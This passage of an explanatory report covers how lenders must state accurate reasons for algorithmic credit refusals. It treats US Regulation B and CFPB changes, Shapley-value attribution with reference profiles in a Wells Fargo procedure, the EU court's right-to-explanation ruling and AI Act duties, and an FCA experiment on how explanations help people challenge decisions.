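In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars confirming that creditors must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

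This weakens the explicit basis for what the examiners ordered, because the CFPB cited the 2022 circular when it wrote that creditors must be able to validate their explanation methods. But the requirement that reasons be accurate comes from the official interpretation of Regulation B, which still applies. A lender probably couldn't be confident of meeting that requirement without testing its method.

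The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, says the new rule covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A practice has a disparate impact if its effect is discriminatory, whether or not the lender intended it. The rule removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B, but Shanklin and colleagues note that it left the notice duty and the ban on disparate treatment in place. The reasons stated in a notice must be the real ones for the notice to help reveal that a lender used a protected characteristic such as race.

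Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are challenging it in court, but they didn't ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. The last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027. The challenge concerns the changes in the new rule, so it is unlikely to affect the notice duty.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

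Nair and colleagues, who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for finding the reasons behind a refusal. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
2. Group closely related features into factors that an applicant would understand.
3. Compute each factor's baseline Shapley value, which is the Shapley value with a single reference.
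4. Name the factors with the largest values.

They work with the log odds of default, meaning the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Their test case was a neural network trained on ten features from simulated records of 50,000 card customers. They constrained the network so that, for example, more delinquencies could never lower the predicted risk. They argue that all credit models should meet such constraints, because otherwise the explanations may not make sense.

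Grouping related features can change the reasons a notice gives. One applicant had a predicted default risk of 86 percent. With features treated separately, the three largest attributions were 1.85 for the number of accounts 30 days past due, 1.71 for the total amount past due, and 1.57 for credit age. A notice with two reasons would therefore have given the applicant much the same reason twice. After grouping, the attributions were 4.48 for delinquency and 1.79 for credit age, so the notice would include both.

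The reference in this test was a profile at the 75th percentile of every feature, with a predicted risk of 1.6 percent. The lender refused anyone above 25 percent, and another applicant had a predicted risk of 29 percent. On the log-odds scale, this applicant was 3.24 above the reference, and the approval line was 3.02 above it. About 93 percent of the difference that the attribution explained would therefore also exist for an applicant exactly on the line.

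### Should the largest shares be the reasons?

Shanklin and colleagues ask whether Shapley values are the right way to rank reasons in a notice. Their example amounts to adding a factor to the running example. Let Q be 1 if the applicant's file shows many recent inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit:

risk score = 4·U·H + 3·D + 2.5·Q

An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5. The table compares this formula with one that applies the 4-point penalty to anyone with high card use, a short history, or both. The reference applicant has none of the problems.

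| Factor | Shapley value, either formula | Drop if corrected alone, both needed for penalty | Drop if corrected alone, either triggers penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card use (U) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Short history (H) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency (D) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries (Q) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that lists the two features with the largest Shapley values would list the delinquency and the inquiries. Suppose the penalty applies only when card use is high and the history is short, and the lender refuses scores of 6 or more. Correcting the card use alone would lower the score to 5.5, and the applicant would get the loan. Correcting only the delinquency would leave the score at 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries would leave it at 7. An error in the recorded card use could therefore have caused the refusal without the notice mentioning card use.

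Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this notice, but it would put both card use and history at zero when either problem is enough to trigger the penalty. The notice would then omit the largest penalty in the file, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against omitting a principal reason. The Shapley notice is better advice here, because correcting the two factors it names would lower the score by 5.5, while correcting the other two would lower it by 4.

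Shanklin and colleagues accept the Shapley ranking only if a reason is defined as a share of the score difference. The regulation doesn't require that definition, since a notice doesn't have to state how much each factor contributed.

If the lender instead reported card use and credit history as one factor, that factor would have 4 points and come first in the notice under either formula. The applicant would then know to check both entries, but wouldn't know whether correcting one would be enough.

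### A reference near the approval line

Shanklin and colleagues are firmer about the reference, which they think should be close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who barely passed. This comparison also matches one of the two official methods and tells applicants where they fell short of the standard. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although the test case used a much stronger profile.

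Changing the reference can matter as much as changing the ranking method. Suppose the lender refuses applicants who score 6 or more, and those who barely pass score 5.5 because they have a delinquency and many inquiries but not high card use or a short history. Against this reference, the Shapley values under 4·U·H + 3·D + 2.5·Q are 2 for high card use, 2 for the short history, and 0 for the other two factors. The notice now lists the two factors that would help most if corrected, although the Shapley method is the same.

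But the lender still has to decide how close is close enough. Some approved applicants score 4 because they have high card use and a short history but no other problems. If these applicants made up half the reference population, the values would be 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.25, and the notice would again name the delinquency and the inquiries.

Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov tested how much this choice matters. In each of five simulations, they explained 400 refusals by comparing every applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose these people either at random or by their similarity to the applicant, measured with the model's decision trees. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32 percent of applicants.

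When they replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data and kept the references the same, the leading reason changed for only about 7 percent of applicants. In these simulations, the choice among near-passing references therefore affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did.

Even a well-chosen comparison may not produce a specific reason. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the revolving credit fields as one block. A large attribution for that block doesn't show whether the notice should say that the balance is too high or that the limit is too low.

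### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European law requires more than a list of factors. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute that began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later disclosed a result to the customer that indicated good credit standing, which did not match the refusal.

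An Austrian court had already found that the company broke the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to disclose. According to the CJEU's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the algorithm is neither concise nor easy to understand.

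The words "actually applied" make this a requirement of faithfulness. If the decision was a refusal, an explanation of a good rating can't meet the requirement, however well it describes the rating. Anyone who has both the decision and the explanation can detect such a mismatch without access to the model.

The court suggested that one appropriate form of explanation could be to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, but it did not require this. In the running example with inquiries, that could mean telling the applicant that normal card use would have led to approval. A list of Shapley values doesn't contain this information.

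A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't set a general rule that excludes the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court can therefore examine evidence that applicants rarely have and may never see, so the applicant depends on the authority's or court's ability to assess it.

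The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people significantly affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems a separate right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except systems for detecting fraud.

An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for these credit systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act's right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it is less clear whether applicants can already use it. The right under the privacy law does not depend on these dates.

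### Do explanations help people challenge a decision?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no rules specifically on explaining AI, but it does require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers make good decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an FCA research note, reports such a test with 8,860 UK adults. Participants judged five fictional credit decisions, knowing that the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right, and the other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause.

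The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it didn't use, and compared the applicant with past applicants. The second showed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction, so it is the closest to a feature attribution. The third combined elements of the first two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the result for the first kind and how much the others differed from it, in percentage points.

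| Outcome | Available data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Noticed overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Noticed that a relevant feature was ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Correct across all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

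Explanations that revealed more about the algorithm made people more confident but less accurate overall. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had followed that logic rather than whether the logic was sound. In one scenario, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt collection accounts. Adding the exact rule to the combined explanation reduced the share of people who challenged this refusal from 71 to 59 percent.

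These results show that an accurate explanation can make a poor decision look acceptable. They don't count against faithfulness, because the exact rule faithfully described the algorithm. The list of available data worked best overall, but it would not by itself satisfy the US rules, since it included factors that the algorithm hadn't considered.

The overall ranking also depends on the mix of errors. Two of the three wrongful refusals came from flawed logic, which participants could recognise only by disagreeing with the algorithm. For wrong data, which applicants are best placed to correct, the feature-based explanation did slightly better than the list of available data. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. Participants also judged invented applicants, whereas someone refused in real life knows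 their own finances and has more reason to check the details.
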